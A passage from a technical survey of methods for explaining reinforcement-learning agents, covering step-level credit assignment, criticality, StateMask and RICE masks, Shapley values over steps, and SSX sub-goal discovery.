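Suppose a pillar stands between the slippery floor and the door in the key-and-door task. After a clean crossing, the agent always passes the pillar on the left. A slip throws it to one side, so it passes on the right. The side has no effect on what follows, but in the recordings the agent succeeds in 90% of episodes with a left pass and 30% of those with a right pass. A return predictor could therefore predict equally well from the frame at the pillar or from the crossing. Yet if someone made the agent pass on the left after a slip, its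 chance of success would still be 30%.

The methods treat the pillar differently. The Deep State Identifier should mark both the crossing and the pillar, because the result could be predicted from either one if it were left out of the mask. EDGE could put its weight on either, because its encoder still retains information about the slip when the agent reaches the pillar. RUDDER gives the pillar no credit if the recording clearly shows the slip, because the prediction has already changed by then. But RUDDER credits whatever first makes the result predictable, even if it isn't a cause. If a lamp at the start showed whether the floor was dry, RUDDER would give the step where the lamp first appears credit that belongs to the crossing.

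More recordings of the same agent would not help, because a left pass would still follow every clean crossing. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes how an agent's policy can create such misleading correlations. This is called policy confounding, and it happens because the policy influences both what the agent has already observed and what it will observe later. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) finds that training with the advantage, Q minus V, reduces the problem by giving less weight to actions that the policy already favours. Both papers are about agents that learn to rely on misleading cues, but a return predictor trained on the same agent's episodes learns from data with the same correlations.

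Varied recordings help more than a larger number of similar ones. If some agents pass the pillar on the left after a slip and still tend to fail, the predictor can learn that the side is irrelevant. The detector trained on ten Pong agents did much better, which would fit this explanation, although Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to broader coverage of the game's states.

Variety is no guarantee, however, because an unrecorded factor may affect both the agent's actions and the result. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* therefore formally requires that an action receive zero credit if it doesn't cause the outcome. In its test of skill against luck, only the advantage and the paper's own method gave zero credit to the irrelevant last action on the luck branch. The paper's method replays the episode with some of the actions replaced. It keeps the recorded result wherever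 the state and action still match the original, and otherwise draws a new one. The new results must come from a simulator or a model of the environment, which recordings alone do not provide.

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, some explanations matched the prediction model well, but randomising the actions they highlighted had little effect on the agent's reward. A return predictor is therefore best used to narrow thousands of steps down to a few candidates. Confirming that a candidate mattered requires changing the action at that step, as Yu and colleagues did in CyberBattleSim and as *StateMask* does systematically.

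### Which recorded transitions an estimate depends on

Recordings can also help estimate how good a policy would be before anyone uses it, which is called off-policy evaluation. For example, a hospital might use records of its doctors' past treatment decisions to estimate how well a proposed treatment policy would work. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) ask which recorded transitions such an estimate depends on. These can be entirely different from the steps that mattered in an episode.

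They define the influence of transition j as the change in the estimated value v̂ when they remove that transition from the data:

Iⱼ = v̂₋ⱼ − v̂.

The method flags a transition if removing it changes the estimate by more than 5%. Recomputing the estimate after each removal would take far too long, so the method uses formulas, derived for several common estimators, that give the exact change directly.

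A transition has a large influence if it leads to unusually high or low rewards and the data contain few similar transitions. A life-saving treatment may therefore have almost no influence if it appears in hundreds of similar records, and a single faulty reading can have a large influence even if it affected no patient.

Gottesman and colleagues found such a reading in intensive-care records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. Their method flagged 6 of 6,863 transitions. One, with an influence of 29%, showed a sharp, untreated drop in blood pressure. An intensive-care doctor noticed that the patient was alert and otherwise stable, and concluded that the drop was either a measurement error or too brief to matter. After the researchers replaced the reading with the previous normal value, the method no longer flagged the transition. The doctor traced another flagged transition to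 an incorrect time stamp.

Influence also depends on the estimator. On the same simulated cancer data, three estimators each gave a different list of the five most influential patient histories. So a flagged transition is one that an estimate is sensitive to, and an expert still has to judge whether the record is wrong or just rare.

In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) removed recorded transitions to explain how a driving agent had learned its decisions. The agent drove in the CARLA simulator and stored its Q values in a table. They logged every update to the table during training, so they could replay the log without certain updates and compare the resulting agents. They focused on "bad experiences", such as collisions, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian.

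On the full driving task, the original agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. Without the bad experiences from the last part of its training, it never reached it. It also failed every time when Irfan and colleagues kept those experiences but removed their penalties. Leaving out the bad experiences also removed more than a fifth of the updates, and the researchers did not test removing equally many ordinary ones. In three of the five earlier training stages, neither change made much difference.

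They also examined 47 decisions made shortly before one of the altered agents failed. In 46 cases, removing or neutralising a small group of bad experiences made the original agent choose the failing agent's action. The median group contained one experience. For example, the agent braked and steered left at one point because accelerating straight ahead from the same state had taken it off the road in training episode 435. Without that experience, it would have accelerated.

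This explains where a preference came from, but not how a particular drive turned out. The decisions may also have been unusually easy to change, because the Q values of the agent's two best actions were often almost equal, with a median gap of 0.009. The exact replay works only for an agent that stores its values in a table. For a neural network, one would have to approximate the effect of removing an experience and then check the approximation.

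## Replacing the agent's actions and measuring the change in return

With a simulator, one can test directly whether a step mattered by restarting the episode there, changing the action and comparing the returns.

The tester should compare reruns that replace the action with reruns that keep it, not with the recorded return. In the key-and-door episode, comparing the recorded return of 1 with the 0.10 expected without the key would give a loss of 0.90, but 0.40 of that is due to luck in the recorded run. If the simulator can also reproduce the recorded chance events, such as the clean crossing, the tester can check whether this particular run would have failed without the key.

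### Criticality

Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, extend the test to several actions in a row. The *criticality* of step t is the return the agent can expect to lose if it acts at random for n steps, starting at t:

c(t,n) = E[return under π] − E[return under π′(t,n)].

Here π is the agent's policy, and π′(t,n) is the same policy with uniformly random actions at steps t to t + n − 1. Criticality has units of reward, so in the key-and-door task a value of 0.25 means the chance of success falls by 25 percentage points.

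For n = 1, criticality equals V(s) minus the average Q over all actions. This is the same as Huang and colleagues' score if the agent takes its best action. With larger n, criticality also measures the harm from several wrong moves in a row.

An agent with six actions has about 2.8 trillion possible sequences of 16 actions, so Grushin and colleagues estimate the average from a sample. They run at least ten trials from each step and continue until the margin of error is no more than 0.2 units of reward. Each trial ends after 459 steps because, with γ = 0.99, later rewards would contribute only about 1% of the total. The method needs a deterministic environment or a simulator that can restore a saved state.

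This is too slow to use while an agent is running, so Grushin and colleagues look for a faster substitute. They use the gap between the highest and lowest Q values or, for agents that output probabilities, between the highest and lowest log probabilities. They tested two agents in each of two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. For each agent, they ran 1,000 episodes, picked one step from each, and measured both the gap and the criticality for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions. They picked half the steps at random and the other half to cover the range of gaps evenly, since large gaps are rare.

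From these measurements, they estimated, for each size of gap, a level that criticality should exceed at most 5% of the time. They used these levels to build lookup tables. The user chooses an acceptable loss of reward, and the table gives the *safety margin*, the number of random actions in a row that should keep the expected loss within that limit. Collecting the data took about a week on one machine, and building the tables took seconds. On steps held back for testing, criticality exceeded the estimated level at most 7% of the time.

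In Beamrider, with a tolerance of one unit of reward, one agent's safety margin averaged 9.2 actions over whole episodes but only 2.5 just before the agent was destroyed. The gap at that last step was among the top 5% of all gaps in 47% of cases for this agent and 22% for the other. Grushin and colleagues suggest that supervising 5% of the first agent's decisions could prevent roughly half of its losses. That seems optimistic, because one step before destruction may be too late to intervene, but the result does show that the gap tends to be large when the agent is in danger.

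Criticality is harder to interpret when the agent makes a mistake, because it can be negative. If the agent leaves the key behind, its chance of success is 0.10, while a random choice would give it 0.35 on average, so the criticality is −0.25. Someone explaining a failed episode should look for large negative values as well as large positive ones.

Random actions can also affect the agent's play after they end. One of the Pong agents often lost less after 32 random actions than after 16. Grushin and colleagues found that the random actions could leave the agent "confused", so that it lost a second point after regaining control, and that this sometimes happened more often after 16 random actions than after 32. The test therefore also measures how well the agent recovers from unfamiliar situations.

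### How StateMask learns which actions to replace

Rerunning every step of many episodes takes a lot of computation. StateMask instead trains a second network, the mask, to recognise states where the agent can act at random without affecting the return. Training the mask requires an environment.

At each state, the mask outputs a probability of replacing the agent's action. A random draw with that probability gives 0 or 1, where 0 keeps the agent's action and 1 replaces it with a different action chosen at random. The agent's policy stays fixed, so training the mask is itself a reinforcement-learning task with two actions, keep and replace.

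If η is the expected return, the mask's objective is to minimise

|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|.

A mask that never replaced anything would achieve a perfect zero. To rule this out, Cheng and colleagues add the constraint

E[mask] ≥ c,

which requires the mask to replace at least a share c of the actions on average. In training, they implement this as a bonus equal to a weight w times the average probability of replacement. The importance score of a step is the probability that the mask keeps the agent's action.

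The absolute value in the objective complicates training. The mask has to raise the return when the masked agent does worse than the original and lower it when the masked agent does better, so it could keep overshooting in both directions. Cheng and colleagues therefore aim to keep each update within the range

η(old mask) ≤ η(new mask) ≤ 2η(original agent) − η(old mask).

If the original agent earns 0.60 and the masked agent earns 0.40, the next version of the masked agent may earn anything from 0.40 to 0.80, since its difference from 0.60 would be no larger than before. The training algorithm only approximates this rule, but the difference shrank steadily in all ten games tested.

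Once trained, the mask can score a step without any reruns. In one match of the strategy game StarCraft II, it gave high scores to the early steps, when the agent built its base and army, and low scores to the last steps, when the opponent had no army left and the agent's units would have destroyed the remaining buildings without further orders.

To check that the masks preserved the return, Cheng and colleagues ran each agent for 500 episodes with and without its mask. The two average returns differed by a mean of 5.17% across the ten games. The difference ranged from 0.00% in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, to 14.98% in DouDizhu, a three-player card game.

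These figures are hard to judge without knowing what share of actions the masks replaced, because a mask that replaced none would also score 0%. Cheng and colleagues report that share for only two of the ten games. In five games, including CartPole and StarCraft II, they set the weight w to zero, so the bonus for replacing actions had no effect. An untrained mask would typically replace about half the actions, and the masks in these five games may have stopped changing once the returns matched. The separate fidelity tests, in which StateMask did better than earlier methods, are stronger evidence that its scores are useful.

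### RICE

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RICE*, simplified the training. Their mask maximises the masked agent's return, with a small bonus α for every replaced action:

reward for the mask = r + α · (1 if it replaces the action, 0 if not).

This works if the masked agent can never do better than the original. To guarantee that, they assume that in every state a random action is, on average, no better than following the policy. If m(s) is the probability of replacement and A_random(s) is the average advantage of a random action, then

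η(masked agent) − η(original agent) = E[m(s) · A_random(s)] / (1 − γ),

where the average is over the states the masked agent visits. The actions it keeps add nothing, because the policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero. Under the assumption, the right-hand side is never positive, so raising the masked agent's return always closes the difference.

The assumption fails when the agent makes a serious mistake. If the agent usually leaves the key behind, a random action improves its chances, so the mask replaces the mistake and scores that step as unimportant. The supplement to the StateMask paper had already reported this problem. When Cheng and colleagues trained masks to maximise the return of four weaker agents, the masked agents outperformed the originals. In the board game Breakthrough, the masked and original agents' returns differed by 28.57%, compared with 12.89% for StateMask,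 and the scores were less faithful to the agent than StateMask's.

On RICE's eight tasks, which included robot control, network defence and driving, the simpler training produced scores about as faithful as StateMask's and took about 17% less time. Those agents also had room to improve, so the assumption may hold well enough once an agent is past the early stages of training.

RICE then uses the scores to improve the agent. It starts some training episodes from a critical state and the rest from the usual starting point, and it gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Cheng and colleagues examined each part of this method on an agent that modifies malware to evade a detector.

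| Training | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Original agent | 33.8% |
| More of the same training | 38.8% |
| Starting only from critical states | 36.2% |
| Mixed starting states | 58.4% |
| Mixed starting states and exploration bonus | 68.2% |

All these rates come from tests that began at the usual starting point. The agent trained only from critical states had a rate of 50.8% when tested from those states, so it had learned to handle them without getting much better at the whole task.

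Using critical states helped much more in some tasks than in others. In the driving task, RICE raised the average reward from 10.30 to 17.03 with critical states and to 11.72 with randomly chosen ones. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the average reward was 3,664 with critical states and 3,649 with random ones, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. One reason may be that a critical state is not always a good place to practise, since, as Cheng and colleagues point out, the agent may already have learned the best action there.

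### MAGIC-MASK

*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) adapts the idea to groups of agents. Each agent has its own mask, and the agents share which states they have already tested so that the others can test different ones. A mask value above 0.5 keeps the agent's action, and a lower value replaces it with a random one. One part of the training objective pulls the average mask value towards 0.5, which prevents the mask from keeping every action. Because the average is pulled towards 0.5 whether a task has many important steps or few, the mask values are more useful for ranking steps than for counting the important ones.

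MAGIC-MASK trains the agents and their masks together, so as it stands it can't explain an agent that is already trained. In four games, randomising the steps that MAGIC-MASK chose lowered the return by 15.0% to 16.2%, against 11.6% to 12.4% for StateMask. Maliha and Hougen take this as evidence of better explanations, but the results are difficult to compare because agents that trained differently may also differ in how much return they lose when their actions are randomised.

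The paper's reporting also has problems. It treats a larger drop as better, but then describes MAGIC-MASK as having the "smallest degradation". It also gives an average reward of 22.5 in Pong, where the maximum is 21. These results need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

### The choice of replacement

The result of a replacement test depends on what replaces the action. Suppose the agent has a 0.60 chance of success if it picks up the key from either the left or the right, 0.10 if it leaves the key, and 0 if it jumps into a pit. Its policy picks up the key from the left 80% of the time, from the right 10%, and leaves it 10%. In the recorded episode, it picked up the key from the left.

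| Replacement | Expected loss | What the loss measures |
|---|---|---|
| Random, own action allowed | 0.275 | The cost of giving up control |
| Random, own action excluded | 0.367 | The cost of doing something else |
| Next-best action | 0 | Whether the agent had an equally good option |
| Worst action | 0.60 | The most harm one action could do |
| Drawn again from the policy | 0.05 | How this choice compares with the agent's usual behaviour |

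Grushin and colleagues allow the random action to match the agent's own action, while StateMask excludes that action. With k actions available, excluding it multiplies the expected loss in return by k/(k − 1), which doubles the loss with two actions but adds only 20% with the six in Pong. The ranking of steps stays the same if every state has the same number of actions, but it can change in a card game, where the number of legal moves can vary from turn to turn.

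Grushin and colleagues considered replacing the agent's action with the worst one, but rejected this because the agent's own estimates determine which action is worst, and if they are wrong, the test can miss a dangerous moment. They also rejected using the variance of the return. Suppose an agent has 21 actions, of which one earns 100 and the rest earn −100. A random choice then earns about 190 less than the best action on average. If the rewards are instead spread evenly from −100 to 100, a random choice earns 100 less on average. The variance is about twice as high in the second case, so ranking by variance would put the two situations in the wrong order.

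Resampling the action from the policy keeps the agent's behaviour realistic. It is the natural choice for agents that write text, because a random word would usually produce nonsense. On average, the loss equals the advantage of the recorded action, so it is always zero under a deterministic policy.

Safety restrictions on the random actions also affect the result. In MAGIC-MASK's highway task, the random actions exclude manoeuvres that would cause a collision, so the test is less useful for finding the moments when a wrong move would cause a crash.

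### When either of two keys would do

Suppose the agent picks up two keys on its way to a door that either key can open. Its chance of success stays at 0.60 if it skips one key but falls to 0.10 if it skips both. A test that changes one step at a time gives each pickup a score of zero, even though together they raise the chance of success by 0.50.

Criticality over several steps can reveal this if the pickups are next to each other. With two actions at each step, two random actions skip both keys a quarter of the time, so the criticality is 0.125. If the keys are far apart, the random actions have to cover every step in between, which makes it hard to tell which steps mattered.

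StateMask considers combinations of replacements, but here its scores for the two keys depend on chance in training. It can replace one pickup without lowering the return as long as it keeps the other, so the best mask gives one key the highest importance and the other the lowest.

Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divide the result of a joint effort among its contributors. Here the contributors, or "players", are the steps of the episode. Let N be the set of steps under study, and let v(S) be the expected return if the agent keeps its own actions at the steps in S while replacements fill the others. The Shapley value of step i is

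φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. In other words, one restores the agent's actions one by one in a random order and records how much the return rises when step i comes back. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders.

In the example with two keys, restoring either pickup first raises the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.60, and restoring the other adds nothing. Each pickup is restored first in half the orders, so its Shapley value is half of 0.50, or 0.25.

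*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the four properties that together uniquely determine this formula. The values add up to the total effect (efficiency). Players that contribute equally get equal values (symmetry), and a player that never changes the result gets zero (null player). If the return is the sum of two parts, each player's value is the sum of its values for those parts (additivity).

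Shapley values can still hide an important difference. Suppose the door has two locks, and the agent needs both keys.

| Door | Loss from skipping one key | Loss from skipping both | Shapley value of each pickup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either key opens it | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| It needs both keys | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The Shapley values are the same for both agents, but a developer would want to know that only the first can miss a key without losing return. The single-step losses show this difference, so both the losses and the Shapley values are worth reporting.

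Most work on Shapley values in reinforcement learning applies them to the features of a state instead of the steps of an episode. Examples include *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) and *ReShap* (2026). *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) follows a three-state episode of the code-breaking game Mastermind and calculates how much each feature of the board contributes to the agent's choice and expected return in each state. This shows which information mattered at each point, but not which guess contributed most to winning the game. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* comes closer to measuring the contribution of each action, since it replaces actions within an episode.

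The amount of computation is one obstacle to applying Shapley values to steps. Ten steps have 1,024 combinations, and a hundred have about 10³⁰. Researchers usually approximate the values by sampling combinations. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead trains a model to estimate them for features. For steps, a practical approach is to pick a few candidates with a faster method and calculate Shapley values only for those.

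Changing one step can also change the agent's state at later steps. If the agent skips the first key and takes another route, it may be far from the second key at the step when it originally picked that key up. The tester then has to decide whether "keeping" that step means repeating the recorded action or letting the policy choose again.

### Helpful and harmful steps that cancel out

Cheng and colleagues point out that StateMask can miss important steps when their effects on the return offset each other. Suppose the agent makes a good choice at one step, where a random action would lower its chance of success by 0.20, and a mistake at another, where a random action would raise the chance by 0.20. If the effects add up, replacing both actions leaves the expected return unchanged. The mask then meets its objective perfectly while marking both steps as unimportant.

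RICE's objective would favor keeping the good choice and replacing the mistake, so only the good choice would get a high score. Rerunning the episode with one action replaced at a time would reveal both, provided the tester keeps the sign of each change in return. Replacing the good choice would lower the return by 0.20, and replacing the mistake would raise it by 0.20.

Effects can also cancel out between episodes, because StateMask compares average returns. Suppose an agent wins 60 games out of 100. A mask that turns ten of those wins into losses and ten of the losses into wins leaves the average unchanged. If someone wants an explanation of one of the ten wins that became losses, the mask has replaced an action that mattered in that game and given it a low score.

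## Finding sub-goals in the states the policy's paths pass through

A replacement test can show that picking up the key mattered, but not that the agent was heading for it beforehand. Strategic State eXplanation (SSX), which Luss and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2023, looks for such destinations in the paths that the policy is likely to take. It sorts the states into groups, called "meta-states", and finds the states through which the agent usually leaves each group. These "strategic states" are the inferred sub-goals.

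### Likely paths as short paths

SSX starts with a graph in which each point is a state and each arrow is a possible move. Let f(s,s′) be the probability that an agent in state s moves to s′ in one step. It depends on both the policy and the environment:

f(s,s′) = Σ π(a|s) · p(s′|s,a), summed over the actions a.

Each arrow has length −log f(s,s′), so a move that is certain has length 0, and less likely moves have longer arrows. A path's probability is the product of its moves' probabilities, so its total length is the negative log of that product, and the shortest path between two states is the most likely one. Suppose the agent can move directly from one state to another with probability 0.3, or go through a third state in two moves with probabilities 0.7 and 0.9. The direct route has length 1.20. The detour has probability 0.63 and length 0.46, so SSX treats it as the shorter path. A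 standard shortest-path algorithm can find the most likely path between every pair of states.

### Counting the paths out of a group

For a group of states Φ, SSX counts how many of the paths that leave the group pass through each state s:

C(s,Φ) = Σ Σ 1[s lies on the likeliest path from s′ to s″].

The first sum runs over every other state s′ in the group, and the second over every state s″ outside it. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

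Suppose a corridor has five positions, which the agent always walks through in the order a, b, d, e, f, and that a, b and d form one group.

| State | Paths out of the group that pass through it | Count |
|---|---|---|
| a | none | 0 |
| b | a to e, a to f | 2 |
| d | a to e, a to f, b to e, b to f | 4 |

Position d, next to the exit, has the highest count, so it becomes the sub-goal. A position's count excludes paths that start there, so position a has a count of zero.

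The count gives every path the same weight, however unlikely it is. Suppose that one time in ten, the agent turns off at a through a side door x, which belongs to the same group and leads to a separate room with five positions. This creates five paths from a through x, so x scores 5 and beats d. Luss and colleagues mention the alternative of adding up the paths' probabilities instead of counting the paths. With that version, d scores 3.8 and x scores 0.5.

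An open room can also have many equally likely routes across it, and SSX keeps only one for each pair of states. The counts in the middle of the room therefore depend partly on how the algorithm breaks ties. If the room has only one door, the door gets its full count however ties are broken, because every route out passes through it.

### Forming the groups

SSX forms the groups with a modified version of spectral clustering, a standard way of dividing a graph into well-connected parts. It first builds a matrix from the likeliest paths between all pairs of states. From the eigenvectors of a related matrix, the Laplacian, it then gives each state a set of coordinates. States that the policy connects well end up close together. The groups are chosen to minimise

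Σ Σ [(s − c_Φ)² − η · C(s,Φ)],

where the sums run over all groups and all states in each group. Here s stands for the state's coordinates and c_Φ for the centre of its group.

The first term keeps well-connected states together. The second makes a state more likely to join a group if many of that group's paths out pass through it. In the corridor, d lies on four paths out if it is grouped with a and b, which lowers the total by 4η, but on none if it is grouped with e and f, because the agent never walks back. The second term therefore puts d at the end of the first stretch.

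The same term would also pull e into the first group, where it would lie on three paths to f. This helps explain why a larger η tends to produce a few large groups, as Luss and colleagues observed. They found the results stable for η up to 5.

The algorithm starts with random groups, moves each state to the group that suits it best, recalculates the centres and repeats until the total hardly changes. Luss and colleagues argue that the procedure must settle because the total falls in every round. But moving one state also changes the path counts of the others, so moves that each look like an improvement could together raise the total.

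The user has to choose the number of groups. Luss and colleagues suggest either trying several numbers and stopping when adding another group helps little, or using knowledge of the task. In their experiments, they chose the number "to satisfy human understanding". This is a sensible way to produce a readable explanation, but it means that readable groups are weaker evidence that the agent's behaviour really divides that way.

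### Choosing the sub-goals

Within each group, SSX looks for states g₁, …, g_m that maximise

Σ C(gᵢ,Φ) − λ · Σ max[P(gᵢ,gⱼ), P(gⱼ,gᵢ)],

where P is the probability of the likeliest path between two states and the second sum runs over all pairs of chosen states. The first term favours states on many paths out. The second penalises pairs of states where the agent can easily get from one to the other, so that the list doesn't fill up with neighbours of the same door.

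Luss and colleagues write γ instead of P and call it the "value" of the most likely path. The penalty works as intended only if "value" means the path's probability. If it meant the path's length, the formula would favor choosing states that are close together.

SSX picks the states one at a time, always taking the one that raises the total most. Luss and colleagues prove that the objective has diminishing returns, meaning that a state adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. Greedy selection often works well for such objectives, but its best-known guarantee also requires that adding a state never lowers the total, and here the penalty can lower it. In the experiments, they kept adding states as long as each raised the total by at least 10%. In the group that contains the task's final goal, the goal itself is the only sub-goal.

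The penalty weight λ can change which sub-goals SSX chooses, even in the corridor. After SSX chooses d for a total of 4, adding b would contribute 2 − λ, because the agent always goes from b to d. With λ = 1, the total rises by 25% and b becomes a second sub-goal. SSX leaves b out only if λ is above 1.6. Luss and colleagues used 50 in one game, 1 in another and 0.1 in two more. In a large state space, where counts can reach the hundreds, a penalty of at most 0.1 per pair would have almost no effect unless the counts were scaled down first.

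### Looking a few moves ahead

Most games have far too many states for this procedure, so SSX usually uses only the states the agent can reach within N moves of its current state. Minipacman, a small version of Pacman, has five possible actions, so six moves could lead to as many as 15,625 states. The actual number is smaller because Pacman and the ghost often move back and forth and return to the same positions. Luss and colleagues found that the number of states grew as if there were only two or three actions per move, which would give between 64 and 729 states after six moves.

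Because of this limit, covering a whole episode requires repeating the calculation at several of its states. SSX uses the recording only to choose those states. Unlike methods that infer sub-goals from the agent's actions, it does not use what the agent did next.

Repeating SSX at every step can produce sub-goals that keep moving. Suppose the agent is at a in the corridor and SSX looks two moves ahead, so it considers only a, b and d. If it has to form two groups, it puts a and b together based on the path counts, and b becomes the sub-goal. By the same reasoning, the sub-goal from b is d, and from d it is e. The agent appears to have a new sub-goal at every step, always one position ahead, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Anyone using SSX to divide an episode therefore needs a rule for when a new sub-goal starts a new stretch. One reasonable approach is to keep the old sub-goal until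 the agent reaches it or moves away from it, and to check that the result holds for several values of N.

Saulières describes two related methods that help when a run strays from the likely paths. One shows the best, worst and most probable futures from a state, so a viewer can compare the actual run with all three. The other draws a map at each step of a taxi's episode, showing the positions the agent expects to visit. However, the agent has to learn this map during training, whereas SSX can explain an agent that has already been trained.

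### What SSX found in four games

The clearest results come from *Four Rooms*, an 11 × 11 grid where the agent walks through doors to a goal in the upper right corner. The grid is small enough for SSX to use every state. When SSX divided the states into four groups, the groups matched the rooms almost exactly, and the sub-goals were the doors. In the two rooms next to the goal's room, the top-ranked door was the one that led directly into the goal's room. The walls alone don't explain this ranking, since the agent could also reach the goal through the other door.

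In Door-Key, the agent has to go through a door to a goal in the next room. Luss and colleagues trained one agent with a locked door, which required a key, and another with an unlocked one. They ran SSX from several states along one path for each agent, looking up to six moves ahead. For the locked door, the sub-goals were to get closer to the key and face it, to pick it up and later to open the door with it. For the unlocked door, the sub-goals were to face the door, go through it and reach the goal. The paper shows only one group from each run, so the full explanations contain more than these sequences.

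One of these sub-goals is puzzling. Near the unlocked door, SSX identified facing the door as the sub-goal, but not moving closer to it. Luss and colleagues respond that the explanation describes the policy, not human intuition. But they also say that in the other version of the game, the starting state limits how close the agent can get to the key. The same limit might explain this sub-goal. Running SSX again from a later state, or with a larger N, would help show whether the sub-goal comes from the policy or the cut-off.

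Minipacman provides better evidence that the sub-goals depend on the policy, because two agents played on the same kind of board with different rewards. The "Eat" agent was rewarded for eating food and the "Hunt" agent for catching the ghost, which Pacman can do only after eating a special pill. The paper gives both six and eight as the number of moves SSX looked ahead.

The Eat agent's sub-goals showed it eating food, avoiding the ghost and ignoring the pill. In one case, it kept eating food even though the ghost had become edible. The Hunt agent's sub-goals showed it eating the pill and then moving towards the ghost, or staying away from the pill while the ghost was near it. These differences match the agents' rewards, and in a user study people told the two agents apart more often with SSX than with a set of rules about their actions.

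Luss and colleagues also compared SSX with the gap between the best and worst action values. For the Eat agent, which lost reward if it ate the pill, the gap was largest where a wrong move would mean eating it. For the Hunt agent, the gap was largest near the ghost, where a wrong move could get Pacman eaten. These are states where the agent has to be careful, not ones it is trying to reach.

In Pong, Luss and colleagues had no access to the opponent's policy, so they estimated the likely paths by simulation. In one scene, the sub-goal was a state in which the agent's paddle was near the bottom of the screen while the ball travelled towards the upper wall. They suggest that the agent was waiting to see where the opponent would move. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by changing the opponent's movements.

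### How stable the sub-goals are

Luss and colleagues tested whether the choice of N affects the sub-goals. They started from various boards along a run of the Hunt agent, varied N from 3 to 6, and compared the top-ranked sub-goals. The table gives the average differences between neighbouring values of N. Differences for Pacman and the ghost are measured in board squares. For food, the difference is the square root of the number of squares where one board has food and the other doesn't.

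| Values of N | Pacman | Ghost | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.85 | 1.36 | 0.57 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.29 | 1.73 | 0.88 |

Pacman's position usually changed by about one square. The ghost's position changed more, which Luss and colleagues expected because the ghost moves at random. But the differences grow from one row to the next, so there is no sign that the sub-goals stabilize as SSX looks further ahead. Some change is natural, since a larger N allows more distant sub-goals. It is hard to tell whether one square is a small difference when Pacman can move only three to six squares in total. A comparison with randomly chosen states would have helped.

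In another test, they removed three random pieces of food from the starting board. Pacman's position in the sub-goal moved by 0.63 squares on average and the ghost's by 1.61. They also tried counting paths to only a sample of the states outside each group, which cut the counting time by about half and moved Pacman's position in the sub-goal by less than one square.

The test of N measures only consistency, although Luss and colleagues describe it as a measure of faithfulness. A method could give the same sub-goal every time and still be wrong about where the agent is heading.

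### Sub-goals and bottlenecks

Researchers had looked for sub-goals in graphs of states long before SSX, but they wanted agents to learn reusable skills, such as getting to a door, that would speed up later learning. Many of their methods search for *bottlenecks*, small sets of states that an agent has to pass through to reach another part of the environment.

McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals*, looked for states that successful runs have in common and unsuccessful runs lack. In 2002, Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, in *Q-Cut*, had the agent build a map of the states it had visited and then found the weakest links between two parts of the map. Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, measured how often a state v lies on the shortest paths between other states:

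b(v) = Σ [σ_st(v) / σ_st] · w_st.

Here σ_st is the number of shortest paths from s to t, σ_st(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and w_st is a weight that can reflect the reward. A state is a sub-goal if its score is higher than those of its neighbours. In a grid with two rooms, the states on either side of the doorway scored highest. In noughts and crosses, the top-scoring board gave the player two ways to set up a fork, a position with two threats to win.

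This measure closely resembles the path count in SSX, but SSX counts only paths that lead out of a group. When several paths are equally short, SSX keeps one, while Şimşek and Barto divide the credit among them. More importantly, Şimşek and Barto's graph includes a move if any action makes it possible, while SSX gives each move a length based on how likely the agent is to make it. For example, if an agent works in one room and never goes through the door to the next, the door is still a bottleneck but isn't one of the agent's sub-goals.

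*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a 2025 overview of how agents learn skills, points out that bottlenecks mostly reflect which moves are possible, not which rewards a task offers. It considers this an advantage for learning, because the same bottlenecks can help with many tasks. But this is a drawback for explaining an episode, because two agents with opposite aims would get the same explanation.

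Some older methods don't fit Luss and colleagues' description of bottlenecks as independent of the policy and based on random paths. McGovern and Barto's method needs successful runs, and Şimşek and Barto describe others that first require the best policy for many different tasks. Rewards can matter too. In one of Şimşek and Barto's grids, crossing certain squares carried a penalty, and the gaps between those squares became sub-goals even though there were no walls. But none of these methods is designed to describe where one trained agent tends to go.

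Either approach would identify the doors in Four Rooms as sub-goals, so finding them is weak evidence that SSX has captured something about the policy. The ranking of the doors and the results for the two Minipacman agents are stronger evidence. The Door-Key results fall in between because both the agent and the environment changed.

### When the agent gets stuck or the states are hard to list

SSX is less suited to an agent that fails by going round in circles. If the agent never leaves the loop, no paths lead out and every state in the loop has a count of zero. If it leaves once in a thousand steps, SSX counts the rare paths out as much as common ones, so it may present a rarely used exit as the agent's sub-goal.

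*Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses a graph of the policy's moves to study this kind of failure. Its agents have to reach different goals in a grid. The graph shows which starting states lead to the goal and which lead to "attractors", places where the agent gets stuck. In an 8 × 8 grid with a narrow passage, one policy moved the agent towards the first goal from most states. For a second goal, near the passage, it led the agent from many states into walls or other attractors, so the agent rarely succeeded. No paths led to a third goal. For a failed episode, knowing which attractor the agent ended up in may be more useful than a list of the exits it might have taken.

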